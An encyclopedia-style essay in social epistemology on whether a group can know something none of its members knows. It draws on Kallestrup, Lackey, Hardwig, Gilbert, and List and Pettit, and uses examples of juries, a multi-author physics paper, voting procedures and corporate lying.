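# Collective knowledge that no individual member of a group possesses

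## What it would be for a group to know something no member knows

Group knowledge is knowledge that people attribute to a group itself, such as a jury, a company, a government, or everyone who works in a science. People often say, for instance, that geologists know how the Himalayas formed but not how the Moon did (an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), and newspapers report what a ministry or an oil company knew and when. Usually some members of the group know the thing too. The harder question is whether a group can ever know something that none of its members knows, and what that would involve. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s within social epistemology, the part of philosophy concerned with how people learn the truth with the help of others.

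Ordinary speech gives some reason to think that groups can know things. In *Who Knows?*, an essay for general readers, the philosopher Jesper Kallestrup points out that people speak of clubs, armies and churches as having knowledge, and would have to revise much of their talk if this were always a mistake. One objection is that people also say flowers know when to blossom, and nobody means it literally. Kallestrup answers that people give groups credit for what they find out and blame them for failing to act on it, which they do not do with flowers. But blame is an unreliable sign of knowledge. Jennifer Lackey wrote in The Philosophers' Magazine that holding the Bush administration responsible for illegitimately invading Iraq requires that it knew, or at least should have known, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. If "should have known" is enough for blame, then a group can deserve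 blame for something it did not know.

### Knowledge and grounds

On the traditional account, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified by evidence or reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) uses a coin flip to show why justification is needed. William flips a coin and, for no particular reason, confidently believes that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he did not know that it would land tails.

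Most philosophers now think that even these three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people looking for water on a hot day who mistake a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true and they had a reason for it, but it was true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many ways to fix the definition, but none has won wide acceptance. For the question about groups, a working definition is enough. Knowledge is true belief held on good grounds, where the grounds, not luck, explain why the belief is true.

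Two of the disputes matter for groups, and one concerns belief. If only something with a mind can believe, and a committee has no mind of its own, then a committee cannot know anything in the sense just given. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, lists several ways to avoid this conclusion. We could require only that a group accept a claim rather than believe it, or count the members' joint acceptance as the group's belief, or grant that a group has a limited kind of mind, with goals and the ability to act on them.

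The other dispute is about where the grounds for a belief can lie. Internalists hold that only what is inside a person's mind can justify her beliefs. Externalists also count outside facts, such as whether the process that produced the belief usually produces true ones. They can therefore more easily accept that a filing system or a computer supplies part of a group's grounds. Whichever side is right, having grounds for a belief is different from basing the belief on them. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and later bases her belief that it is dangerous on a black cat crossing the street. Similarly, a group's members can hold good evidence between them that the group does not use in forming its belief.

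### The summative view

On the simplest account, to say that a group knows something is to say something about its members. Anthony Quinton gave the standard statement of this view in 1975, in a passage that Christian List quotes in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. Quinton wrote that talk of a group's beliefs and emotions is "plainly metaphorical" and that ascribing a mental state to a group is "an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". For example, if someone says that industrial workers as a class are determined to resist laws against trade unions, this means only that all or most of those workers are determined to do so. Quinton called such ascriptions summative, which gave the summative view of knowledge its name. On this view, which some philosophers call deflationism, a group knows something only if enough of its members know it.

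In the majority form of the summative view, a group knows something if and only if most of its members do. This fits an appointment panel that knows the employment legislation, an example from Kallestrup's *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (2025), but it fits organisations with a hierarchy badly. A university can know that it faces a deficit when only its senior management has seen the figures, and a government may not know something that a slight majority of its rank-and-file civil servants happen to know. Defenders of the summative view therefore changed the condition, so that a group knows something if and only if a significant number of its operative members, those with authority to decide for the group, know it. "Significant number" is deliberately vague because in some groups a single person at the top is enough.

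Kallestrup considers two further amendments. Suppose every operative member knows something but keeps quiet for fear of mockery, so none knows that the others know it. The group can act only through its members, and no member has reason to do her part in an action if, for all she knows, the rest see no point in it. So the operative members must also know that the others know. The second amendment is needed because two groups can have the same members. Suppose the same seven students make up a library committee and a squash club, and all seven know that the library is short of textbooks. The shortage is a matter for the committee to act on, not the club. So the members must have the knowledge in their capacity as members of the group in question.

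All of these amendments, even the most generous one, on which one person with executive power is enough, keep the claim that somebody in the group has to know the thing. On the non-summative view, which some authors call inflationism, a group can know something that none of its members knows. This view allows that plenty of group knowledge is just what the members know, so one sound example is enough to establish it, and defenders of the summative view have to explain away every example.

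In one of Kallestrup's examples, twelve jurors hear a case of careless driving, and the police report, camera footage and eyewitnesses show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant drove the van. Each juror has also heard, from a usually reliable source who is wrong this time, that the defendant was at home. The judge tells them to disregard this as hearsay. For each juror the rumour is a defeater, meaning contrary evidence or a doubt that removes the justification for a belief, so no juror knows that the defendant is guilty. According to Kallestrup, the jury does know it, because the jury may not consider the rumour. Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine its source, which has no bearing on how good the evidence is, so the jury may be legally right to convict without knowing that the defendant is guilty. Kallestrup replies that a criminal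 court has no way of weighing evidence apart from its legal rules. Even if so, the same rule would also have excluded a true rumour, so the jury's avoidance of a false one seems little more than luck.

### Supervenience on members' minds

In the jury example, the group's knowledge still depends on what its members have heard, how they deliberated and which rules they followed. A philosopher would say that the jury's knowledge supervenes on facts about its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*, one set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. Supervenience on members' minds is the claim that what a group knows cannot change unless something changes in the minds of its members.

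Hiller and Randall (2022) argue in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that what a group knows can change without any change in its members' minds. In one of their examples, the thousand members of the Pi Society want to know the first million digits of pi between them. Each memorises a different run of a thousand digits, and a list of names records the order in which to recite. One night the list burns and nobody notices. No member's mind has changed, but the society can no longer produce the digits in order, and Hiller and Randall conclude that it has stopped knowing them.

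A defender of supervenience can answer that the society never knew the million digits. It had a thousand members who each knew a thousand digits, and instructions for combining them, which the fire destroyed. Much depends on whether being able to produce a true answer on demand counts as knowing it, and people's intuitions about that differ even for a single person who looks answers up in a notebook.

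One can reject the summative view and still accept supervenience. Kallestrup does, holding that some group knowledge goes beyond what any member knows, but that all of it depends on members' states, how they deliberate and how their roles connect them. Hiller and Randall reject both claims and defend a version of Alexander Bird's account of what scientific communities know.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

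Examples of group knowledge differ in where the conclusion is and who, if anyone, has put it together. Later sections distinguish three situations, called "scattered pieces", "unread result" and "trusted conclusion", because an argument that works for one can fail for another.

In a case of scattered pieces, members hold the parts of an answer but nobody has combined them. Hiller and Randall discuss Lackey's example of three police officers in Chicago. One knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, has gone missing from the Rogers Park neighbourhood. Another lives next door to the family and saw Jimmy leave that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third, on patrol in the next neighbourhood, saw a child of seven in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. Together these facts make it very likely that the child with the man was Jimmy, but nobody has drawn the inference. Hiller and Randall defend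 the view that a group can know something no member knows, but they say that the department does not know where Jimmy was. They compare it to one person who knows three facts and hasn't yet seen what they imply. The department may well deserve blame for having no way to bring the reports together.

American courts disagree about whether a company knows facts that are scattered among its employees. In the case that reached a federal appeals court as *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one facet of a currency-reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved, and called such an instruction necessary where a large company divides its work into compartments. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's article, reports that some courts have since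 endorsed the idea but that acceptance is far from universal. The instruction credits the bank only with the separate facets, each of which some employee did know. Whether the bank also knows what the facets jointly imply is a further question, and in the Chicago case nobody drew that inference.

An unread result is a conclusion that some procedure has produced, in a document or a machine, and that nobody has read. Hiller and Randall change the Chicago case to include one. Every officer now files reports to a central system, which collates them and prints out Jimmy's probable whereabouts. A clerk carries the page to the mayor without looking at it. Hiller and Randall hold that the department knew where Jimmy probably was before the mayor read the page, because it had set up a working system for that purpose. If the system had broken down that morning without anyone noticing, the officers'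 minds would have been the same, but the department would not have known. The case is weakest on belief, because although the print-out is true and well grounded, it takes some argument to show that anybody, including the department, believes it.

In a case of a trusted conclusion, someone believes the answer on other people's word, and nobody holds all the grounds for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a company whose machines are so complicated that no one person understands every part. We can add a manager who has to approve a new model and believes it is safe because the heads of the brake, software and frame teams have each told her that their part is. Learning something by being told it, in speech or writing, is called testimony. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* explains, philosophers disagree about whether a listener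 needs independent reasons to think a speaker trustworthy or only needs to lack reasons for doubt, but the manager could pass either test. If she does, she knows that the machine is safe, so the case is compatible with the summative view, even though no member understands why the machine is safe.

Judges in the United States have distinguished relying on a colleague's judgment from combining information scattered among officers. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a patrolman's search of a pick-up truck that a drug task force had told him to stop, although he did not know the details of its investigation. A ruling by the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, likewise lets an officer act on a colleague's instruction if the colleague had sufficient information, but it forbids courts to "aggregate bits and pieces of information from among myriad officers". When an instruction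 is lawful, some officer has already judged the evidence sufficient. The manager's position is harder than the patrolman's, since nobody in her company has looked at all the evidence together.

In *Who Knows?*, Kallestrup imagines a physicist who confirms an interpretation of string theory and a mathematician who proves that, if that interpretation is correct, parallel universes exist. They never discuss their results. An assistant who understands neither the physics nor the mathematics inserts both results into a pre-written draft and publishes it. Until someone takes in the last line, the paper is an unread result. It becomes a trusted conclusion once the assistant reads that line and believes it because both colleagues are good at their jobs. The evidence has not changed, so whether the team has only now come to know that parallel universes exist depends on how much weight one gives to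 someone's believing it.

The same question arises whenever many people with limited time each do part of a problem too big for one person, because whoever gives the final answer will have seen only a fraction of the work behind it. HCH is an extreme case. It is an imagined tree of time-limited copies of one person who answer a question together, and it is not obvious whether any copy, or the whole tree, knows the answer they produce.

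## Hardwig's dilemma about knowing on trust, from 1985

Whoever announces the result of a large experiment has to take most of the work on trust. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that philosophers must therefore accept either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that a community knows some things that no single person does. Both options go against a long tradition of intellectual self-reliance. John Locke, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that "other men's opinions floating in one's brain" were not real knowledge.

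### Reasons for trusting an expert

Hardwig starts with ordinary beliefs that he holds without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them.

Suppose a cancer researcher tells a layman that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. The layman has not read the studies, could not have carried them out, and might not understand them if he tried. But he has good reason to think the researcher has done the necessary work. Hardwig concludes that the layman's belief is rational, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

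According to Hardwig, the layman's reasons are evidence about the researcher, not about laetrile. He argues that the case against laetrile is no stronger after the layman hears about the studies than it was before. He also argues that a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the evidence itself. The first claim is disputable. The researcher's case is no stronger, but the layman's is, because an expert's word makes it more likely, given everything the layman has to go on, that laetrile is useless. Hardwig expected this objection and replied in a footnote that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that the layman's reasons depend on the researcher's.

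Hardwig thinks that a layman who tried to check everything for himself would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can ask other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good, but then he relies on the other doctors. A layman may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who is biased or lying, and where the experts disagree he may have to suspend judgment. Otherwise he should defer, even if the expert has dismissed an objection that still seems good to him.

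### The paper with 99 authors

All this concerns whether a belief is reasonable, and knowledge seems to need stronger grounds. But Hardwig points out that specialists rely on one another much as laymen rely on specialists. His main example is a particle physics paper from 1983, which reported how readily a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. The paper had 99 authors and was three and a half pages long.

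William Bugg, a physicist on the team, explained to Hardwig how they had done it. Building the equipment and improving the Stanford accelerator took about 50 person-years (a person-year is one person's work for a year). About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places analysed the data, looking through more than two million pictures and measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

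Hardwig says many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Even a very patient physicist could not have done the whole thing alone, because the results would have been obsolete long before the work was finished. Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years.

Hardwig reduces such cases to a pattern with five people, in which the small letters stand for claims:

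- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also that if n and o are both true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Suppose that nobody could find out p any other way, and that D and E have only other people's word for m, n and o. Does anyone know p? Hardwig admits that a "courageous enough" philosopher could say no, but then most scientific research would never produce knowledge, because it is cooperative. If D or E does know p, then people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. If that is unacceptable, perhaps the community of A, B, C, D and E knows p, although no one in it does. D and E could then say "We know that p" but not "I know that p".

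Hardwig tentatively prefers to say that the community knows. This answer "may be the more epistemologically palatable" because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it and having the evidence for it. But it means that the knower no longer has to be a person.

This answer may not preserve the old idea. Every piece of evidence belongs to some member of the community, and D has drawn the final inference, so the five have a stronger claim to collective knowledge than the Chicago police officers whose reports nobody combined. But A and B may never have heard of p. If having a member who understands each part is enough for the community to understand p, then a class in which each pupil has read a different chapter of a textbook understands the whole book.

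The vicarious answer also suits the summative view better than Hardwig's preference suggests. His example is a trusted conclusion, since D and E both believe p. If believing p on good authority is enough for knowledge, the summative view can accept the example, as it could accept the case of the manager who approved the machine.

Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, rejects the choice. On his account, the physicists' result is collective knowledge because the collaboration has access to the right kind of evidence for it. It does not follow that any person or group knows it. This avoids the puzzle about what sort of thing a knowing community is, and Faulkner concludes that people can learn from a group's word without the group being a knower.

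### Whether good informants are enough

Several philosophers replied to Hardwig that people who trust experts have good enough evidence of their own. Jonathan Adler argued that we soon hear the same report from several sources, which tend to converge on the truth. Alvin Goldman pointed to track records, since a layman who cannot check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Elizabeth Fricker argued that scientists know a good deal about their colleagues' competence and honesty.

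In his 2015 article *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, Boaz Miller replies that Hardwig's critics show only that people have some evidence for trusting experts, not enough for knowledge. Teams often perform an expensive experiment only once, so all later reports of it go back to one source. Borrowing a comparison from Wittgenstein, Miller says that relying on several such reports is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Goldman himself conceded that at the frontiers of science there is seldom anything as clear as an eclipse to check. A good reputation can even make things worse, since a scientist who has one knows that others are less likely to check. In 2013 a graduate student found serious calculation errors in an influential study of public debt by two Harvard economists, which thousands of economists had cited without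 noticing the errors.

Miller's main argument is a thought experiment about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicts that the sun bends starlight. In 1919 Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of an eclipse had confirmed the theory. The historians John Earman and Clark Glymour later argued that he had discarded eighteen photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the full results would have favoured Newton. (Another historian, Daniel Kennefick, thinks there was a good reason. Miller finds this speculative and says the argument does not depend on who is right about Eddington, because similar cases are common.) In the thought experiment, Hyde, an ordinary newspaper reader, sees the headline and believes that Einstein was right. Jekyll reads the same headline in an imaginary world where Eddington's team did everything properly. The two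 have the same evidence and form the same true belief. But according to Miller only Jekyll knows that Einstein was right, so the difference must lie in the evidence that other people hold.

One objection is that Hyde had a good reason but was right only by accident, like the travellers deceived by the mirage. Miller replies that it is no accident when scientists announce more than their data support. In a 2005 survey of about 3,200 scientists, 15.5 per cent admitted dropping observations because of a gut feeling that they were inaccurate.

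But if this is so common, it becomes harder to see how Jekyll knows. The scientists he relies on had the evidence, but by Miller's own account they might well have announced the same result without it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, describe a similar case of Jennifer Lackey's. Jill has seen an orca and says so, but she would have said so anyway to promote a whale-watching business. Lackey concludes that the person Jill tells does not come to know that there was an orca. Jekyll seems to be in much the same position. Miller answers that if Jekyll does not know, then we do not know much of what we think we have learned from experts. That is a reason to hope that Jekyll knows, but it does not explain how he can.

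Even if Miller is right about both men, Jekyll is one person and he knows that Einstein was right, though he lacks the grounds that the community has. So the argument does not refute the summative view, and Miller is fairly clear about this. The thesis is that knowledge can be a shared good, as a language is, and it does not require communities to have beliefs of their own. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Miller says more generally that whether a person knows something may depend on what other members of the community have or have done. One argument there is that the evidence for some claims is too vast for anyone to review alone, as with some very long mathematical proofs.

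De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, sets a more demanding condition, on which scientific knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another so strongly that only a collective can meet the requirement of justification. Hardwig's pattern of five people does not quite fit, because the dependence runs one way. E relies on D, but A does not rely on anyone. The physics experiment fits better, because each of the five groups analysed part of the data and none could justify the final figure without trusting the others. Still, one can agree that the justification takes a collective and also think that an individual author knows the result once the work is done.

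Duncan Pritchard defends individual knowledge of this kind. His example in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022) is a researcher who relies on a colleague to report how an instrument is calibrated. She knows the colleague's credentials and track record and would notice an obvious mistake. Although the colleague has done much of the work, Pritchard thinks the researcher knows, because her own judgment plays a significant part in her being right. He allows that a team as a whole might sometimes deserve the credit in a way that no member does, but he thinks those who believe in this sort of group knowledge must show that a given case is not something simpler.

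The calibration example is an easy one, though. A newspaper reader in 1919 would not have noticed an obvious mistake in Eddington's figures, and neither would most physicists who read only the published paper. Uygun Tunc's *Collective scientific knowledge without a collective subject* (2021) offers a defence that does not depend on the hearer's ability to spot errors. If the members of a large collaboration do not know what it has found, then either nobody learns anything from the most successful research there is, or only some entity above the individuals does. Uygun Tunc finds this absurd and suggests that collaborations produce knowledge and individuals possess it, provided that the research process reliably produces evidence and there is a reliable process for criticising that evidence.

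Both conditions concern the community, so Miller could accept them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a sound research process is part of a person's grounds or only necessary for her to have them. Either way, she can know the result, provided the process was sound. Vicarious knowledge is therefore a better answer to Hardwig's dilemma than he thought.

### Learning from someone who does not know

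Everyone in Hardwig's pattern knows what they pass on. Many philosophers, including Robert Audi, Michael Dummett, Angus Ross and Michael Welbourne, think this is necessary because testimony can pass knowledge on but cannot create it, so at least the original source must have known. Graham and Bachman compare relying on a speaker who doesn't know to asking someone as broke as you are to pay your bar bill.

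Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes the 2008 version of Lackey's best-known counterexample, which is about a fourth-grade teacher named Stella. She is a devout Christian who has believed in creation since she was very young and so does not believe in evolution. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports. After consulting good sources, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her, and it seems that they now know it, though Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it.

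Paul Faulkner and Peter Graham reply that the biologists whose work Stella consulted did know, and that their knowledge reached the children through her even though she lacked it herself. Lackey instead argues that the children know because what Stella says is reliable, whatever she or anyone before her believes.

Graham changed the case to separate these explanations. On a school trip, another creationist teacher finds a fossil, correctly works out that it belonged to an extinct creature, and tells the children that such creatures lived on that spot millions of years ago. No biologist knew this beforehand, so if the children know it, they are the first people who do. Tyler Burge answers that the knowledge was spread along the chain. The biologists knew the theory, and the teacher knew what the fossil looked like and made a sound inference from the two. On this view, knowledge still has to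 come from somewhere, but no single person needs to have had it.

Audi raises a different objection. If Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, her pupils cannot learn that something is true from her word alone. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they are relying on more than her word. Carter and Nickel therefore imagine a case in which the teacher is free to choose what to teach. Three physicists share a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them unexpectedly observes the particle, and the other two repeat the experiment and recommend the paper to *Nature*, but none of them believes the result. Stella, who doesn't believe it either, chooses to teach it in an optional physics course. Carter and Nickel think that her students come to know that the particle exists.

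The speakers in all these cases lack only belief. The teacher with the fossil and the three physicists have grounds that would be good enough for anyone who did not share their religion. So the cases give some reason to think that a hearer can know something that no speaker knew, but they do not show that a hearer can know something for which nobody had good grounds.

This matters to someone who assembles partial reports, as D does. D works out that p is true from what B and C tell him, so he can be the first to know it even if testimony never creates knowledge. But in that case B and C must each have got their reports from someone who knew, and a single report that nobody in the chain believed would stop D from knowing p. On Lackey's account, D could still know p as long as that report was reliable.

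Faulkner gives an example that favours Lackey on this point, although he rejects her wider account. On the USS *Palau*, a team of eight worked out the ship's position from bearings and a depth reading. Suppose the man who plots the position has a paranoid belief that all depth readings are wrong, but still follows the procedure exactly. His superior can learn from him where the ship is.

A conclusion drawn from many reliable reports can itself be unreliable. Suppose an answer is right only if twenty reports are all correct, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that all twenty are correct is about 82 per cent. The person who combines them may therefore have excellent reason to believe each report but not enough reason to claim to know the answer.

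## Group belief by joint commitment and by voting, from 1987

If a community can know something, as Hardwig tentatively suggested, it must also be able to believe it. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert proposed that people form a belief as a group by openly agreeing to uphold it together. Philip Pettit, often writing with Christian List, later studied how a group can form beliefs by combining its members' separate judgments through a procedure such as voting. Either way, a group can end up with a belief that none of its members holds.

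### Joint commitment

Gilbert and Pilchman give an example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe meets Karen and, to be pleasant, remarks that it is a lovely day. Karen, to be agreeable, says that it is. They then run into Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" This seems a correct report of what the two think as a pair, whatever each privately thinks of the weather.

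According to Gilbert, the members of a population collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body. Someone who decides to go to the shop has a personal commitment, which he can end by changing his mind. To commit themselves jointly, people must openly express their readiness to be bound together, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. After that, nobody can withdraw alone unless the others have some understanding that allows it. Believing something "as a body" means speaking and acting, where it matters, as mouthpieces of a single believer would. If Karen and a companion jointly believe that it is a lovely day, Karen may still say that she personally has doubts, but she may not flatly deny it when she speaks for the pair.

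The same thing happens in larger discussions. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a philosophy department whose weekly meeting has dragged on for hours. One professor says that it has gone on long enough, there is a general murmur of assent, and the department now believes this, even if no professor personally does. One may have murmured to please a powerful colleague and another out of politeness, and in principle all of them could have had such reasons.

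Gilbert's main evidence for the account is that people who have formed a view together think they may rebuke one another for denying it. If the professor who proposed ending the meeting then complained that it had been too short, the others could object. People who merely happen to share an opinion have no obligation to one another to uphold it, so the summative view does not explain the rebukes. But people who have agreed to keep a secret or tell the same false story can also rebuke one another, so the rebukes are good evidence of an agreement but weaker evidence that the agreement amounts to a belief.

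### Which evidence counts as the group's

A group can jointly commit to something false or groundless, so to know something it must also have good grounds for it. Frederick Schmitt extended Gilbert's idea to grounds. Jennifer Lackey explains in The Philosophers' Magazine that, on such accounts, a group has a reason if its members jointly accept it as the group's reason. Whether the reason is good depends on the ordinary tests, such as whether it rests on adequate evidence.

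Schmitt's example, which Kallestrup retells in *Who Knows?*, is a trial like the careless-driving one described earlier. Here, however, the admissible evidence leaves room for reasonable doubt, and the judge excludes a true hearsay report that the defendant caused the accident. Each juror therefore knows that the defendant is guilty, but the jury does not, because it may not use the hearsay. Since the jury knows less than its members, the case is no evidence that a group can know something none of its members knows.

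Lackey describes a murder trial that comes closer, in which the jurors have heard, as hearsay, that someone saw the defendant fleeing with blood on his clothes. Going by the admissible evidence alone, the jury justifiedly believes that he is innocent, while no juror does. Lackey presents this as the non-summative theorist's example, not as her own view. Even if the jury's belief is justified, it is hard to count it as knowledge. If the hearsay correctly points to guilt, the jury is wrong, and if it is misleading, the jury is right only by luck, as in the trial with the false rumour. An acquittal also means only that the prosecution has not proved its case, which a jury can think without believing that the defendant is innocent.

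Lackey's own objection is that a group could choose its evidence to suit its interests. Suppose everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the research on smoking and lung cancer, and believes that it gives the company a reason to put warnings on its packets. Because warnings would be expensive, nobody will accept the research as a reason for the company to add them. On the joint acceptance account, the company has no such reason. If the only studies it accepts are a few small ones whose subjects happened to stay healthy, the account implies that it is even justified in believing that smoking is harmless.

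Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that a group is also responsible for evidence it ought to have. A physicist who avoids every talk and article that might contradict his pet theory is not justified in believing it, and the company is not justified in its belief either. This deals with the example, but it means that what the members know limits what the group can be justified in believing, whatever they agree to accept, because part of the reason the company ought to have the evidence, as Schwengerer says, is that its members already know about the studies. A defender also has to explain why a court may disregard what its jurors have heard when a company may not disregard what its staff have read. The natural explanation is that the court's rule helps it to reach the truth, which Lackey denies about hearsay.

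### Voting on the premises

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Laurence Sager noticed that courts with several judges can reach strange results by voting. List and Pettit generalised the problem. Suppose three judges must decide whether a company owes a customer damages. The company owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract, the company broke it, and the breach caused the customer's loss.

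| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Caused the loss? | Company liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority views are not, since a majority accepts each of the three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, it will hold the company liable although all three judges think it is not liable. If it votes on the conclusion, it will clear the company unanimously but cannot say which condition the customer failed to meet.

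In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any group that has to judge at least two separate claims and also whether they are all true together. No procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of judgments from each member;
- treat all members alike;
- decide every claim by the same rule;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

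Voting only on the premises gives up the third requirement, because the group never votes on the conclusion. Some philosophers base an account of group belief on this procedure, which *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) states formally. A group believes a conclusion when three things hold: the conclusion is true if and only if certain premises are all true, each operative member believes the conclusion if and only if she believes all the premises, and a majority of operative members believe each premise. By this definition, the court believes that the company is liable.

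It is much less clear that the court could know it. Suppose that each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others, and that each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand. In a 2 to 1 vote, one vote on each side cancels out, and the remaining vote leaves an 80 per cent chance that the premise is true. The chance that all three premises are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the court would be more or less guessing.

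Majority voting on premises is more reliable in larger groups. Suppose 199 people vote on the same three premises, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right about any one of them. A member who accepts all three has about a 22 per cent chance of being right about them all, so no member knows the conclusion from her own judgment. But the majority will be right about each premise more than 99 per cent of the time, and right about all three roughly 99 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is true, about 78 per cent of the members will personally reject it.

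So a vote can provide excellent grounds for a conclusion that no voter was in a position to know. The calculation assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. People who have heard the same arguments often do not, and in that case 199 votes may be no better evidence than a handful. Anyone who reads the totals and understands the procedure can know the conclusion too, so the group can know something that none of its members knows only until one of them does this.

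Lackey gives an example in which majority rule leads to contradictory group beliefs. Ninety-nine prison guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good reason to think that it is Alan alone, a third Bart alone, and a third Chris alone. All 99 justifiedly believe that someone is planning an escape. For each man, however, a majority of 66 to 33 justifiedly believes that he is not planning one. By majority rule, the group therefore believes both that someone is planning an escape and that no one is.

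Lackey's own account is meant to avoid this. On this account, a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the grounds of their beliefs, added together, are not substantively incoherent. The first condition rules out any group belief that no member holds. The second implies that the guards as a group do not believe that anyone is planning an escape, although each of them does, yet a prison governor who heard this from all 99 would surely tighten security. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Lackey's book on groups, Ball questions whether an account of belief should include a condition about grounds, since a person can believe something for incoherent reasons or for none.

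### Belief or only acceptance

Several philosophers grant that groups do what Gilbert describes but deny that it is belief. They draw on L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief, which is a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance, which is a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer may believe that her client is guilty but not accept it when she writes her closing speech. K. Brad Wray argued in 2001 that what Gilbert calls collective belief is a kind of acceptance. Later critics added that people can accept things at will, for practical reasons and for particular occasions, but cannot simply decide to believe them.

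Gilbert and Pilchman reply that only the one who accepts something can will the acceptance, and that some groups do not exist until they have a belief. For example, six strangers may be sitting in a train compartment, each minding their own business, when one says that it is far too stuffy and the others agree. On Gilbert's account this agreement is what makes them a group, so the group cannot have willed its own belief beforehand.

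The reply is less convincing for groups that already exist. Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe that their future is bright. Gilbert points out that they do not believe it as a couple until one of them says that it is bright and the other concurs. Raul Hakli answers that this step takes nothing special. He seems to be right, because a person who resolves to believe that her future is bright cannot do so just by announcing it. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that collective belief may be neither belief nor acceptance as philosophers define them for individuals, and think it should be studied on its own terms.

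Whether a group's view is called belief or acceptance matters less for knowledge than whether the view depends on its grounds. A jury decides deliberately, but if it would have decided otherwise on different evidence, its verdict rests on the evidence much as a careful person's belief does. Hakli defends an account of group knowledge in which groups accept what they know rather than believe it. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, add that individuals also form many beliefs by slow deliberation, so deliberateness alone does not disqualify a group's view from being a belief. Gilbert's account, however, allows a group to adopt a view for reasons unconnected with its truth, which is a problem for counting that view as knowledge.

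### Groups that lie

Lackey presses this point in *Group belief*, an article for Oxford University Press. In Lackey's example, every director of Philip Morris believes that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, the directors openly agree on the official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they publish this in the company's advertisements. It is natural to say that the company is lying. But a liar states what it believes to be false, and on the joint acceptance account the company believes its advertisements, because its directors have jointly accepted the claims in them.

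Schwengerer accepts this consequence and holds that the company is making a blameworthy mistake rather than lying, either by failing to fit its beliefs to its evidence or by failing to have the evidence it should have. He adds that, on this account, a group does lie when it first agrees that something is true and then agrees to deny it. So whether the company lied would depend on whether the directors had formally agreed that smoking is dangerous. This is hard to accept, since the directors know the truth either way and want to keep it from the public.

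*Group belief reconceived* (De Ridder 2022) instead revises the account so that a joint commitment counts as a belief only if the operative members also believe that the procedure by which they formed it is likely to produce true answers. The directors do not believe this about their procedure, so the company does not believe its advertisements. Lackey had argued that no such link to truth could work, because wishful thinking and group polarisation produce real beliefs without being sensitive to the truth. De Ridder answers that the members need only believe that their procedure is reliable, even if they are wrong.

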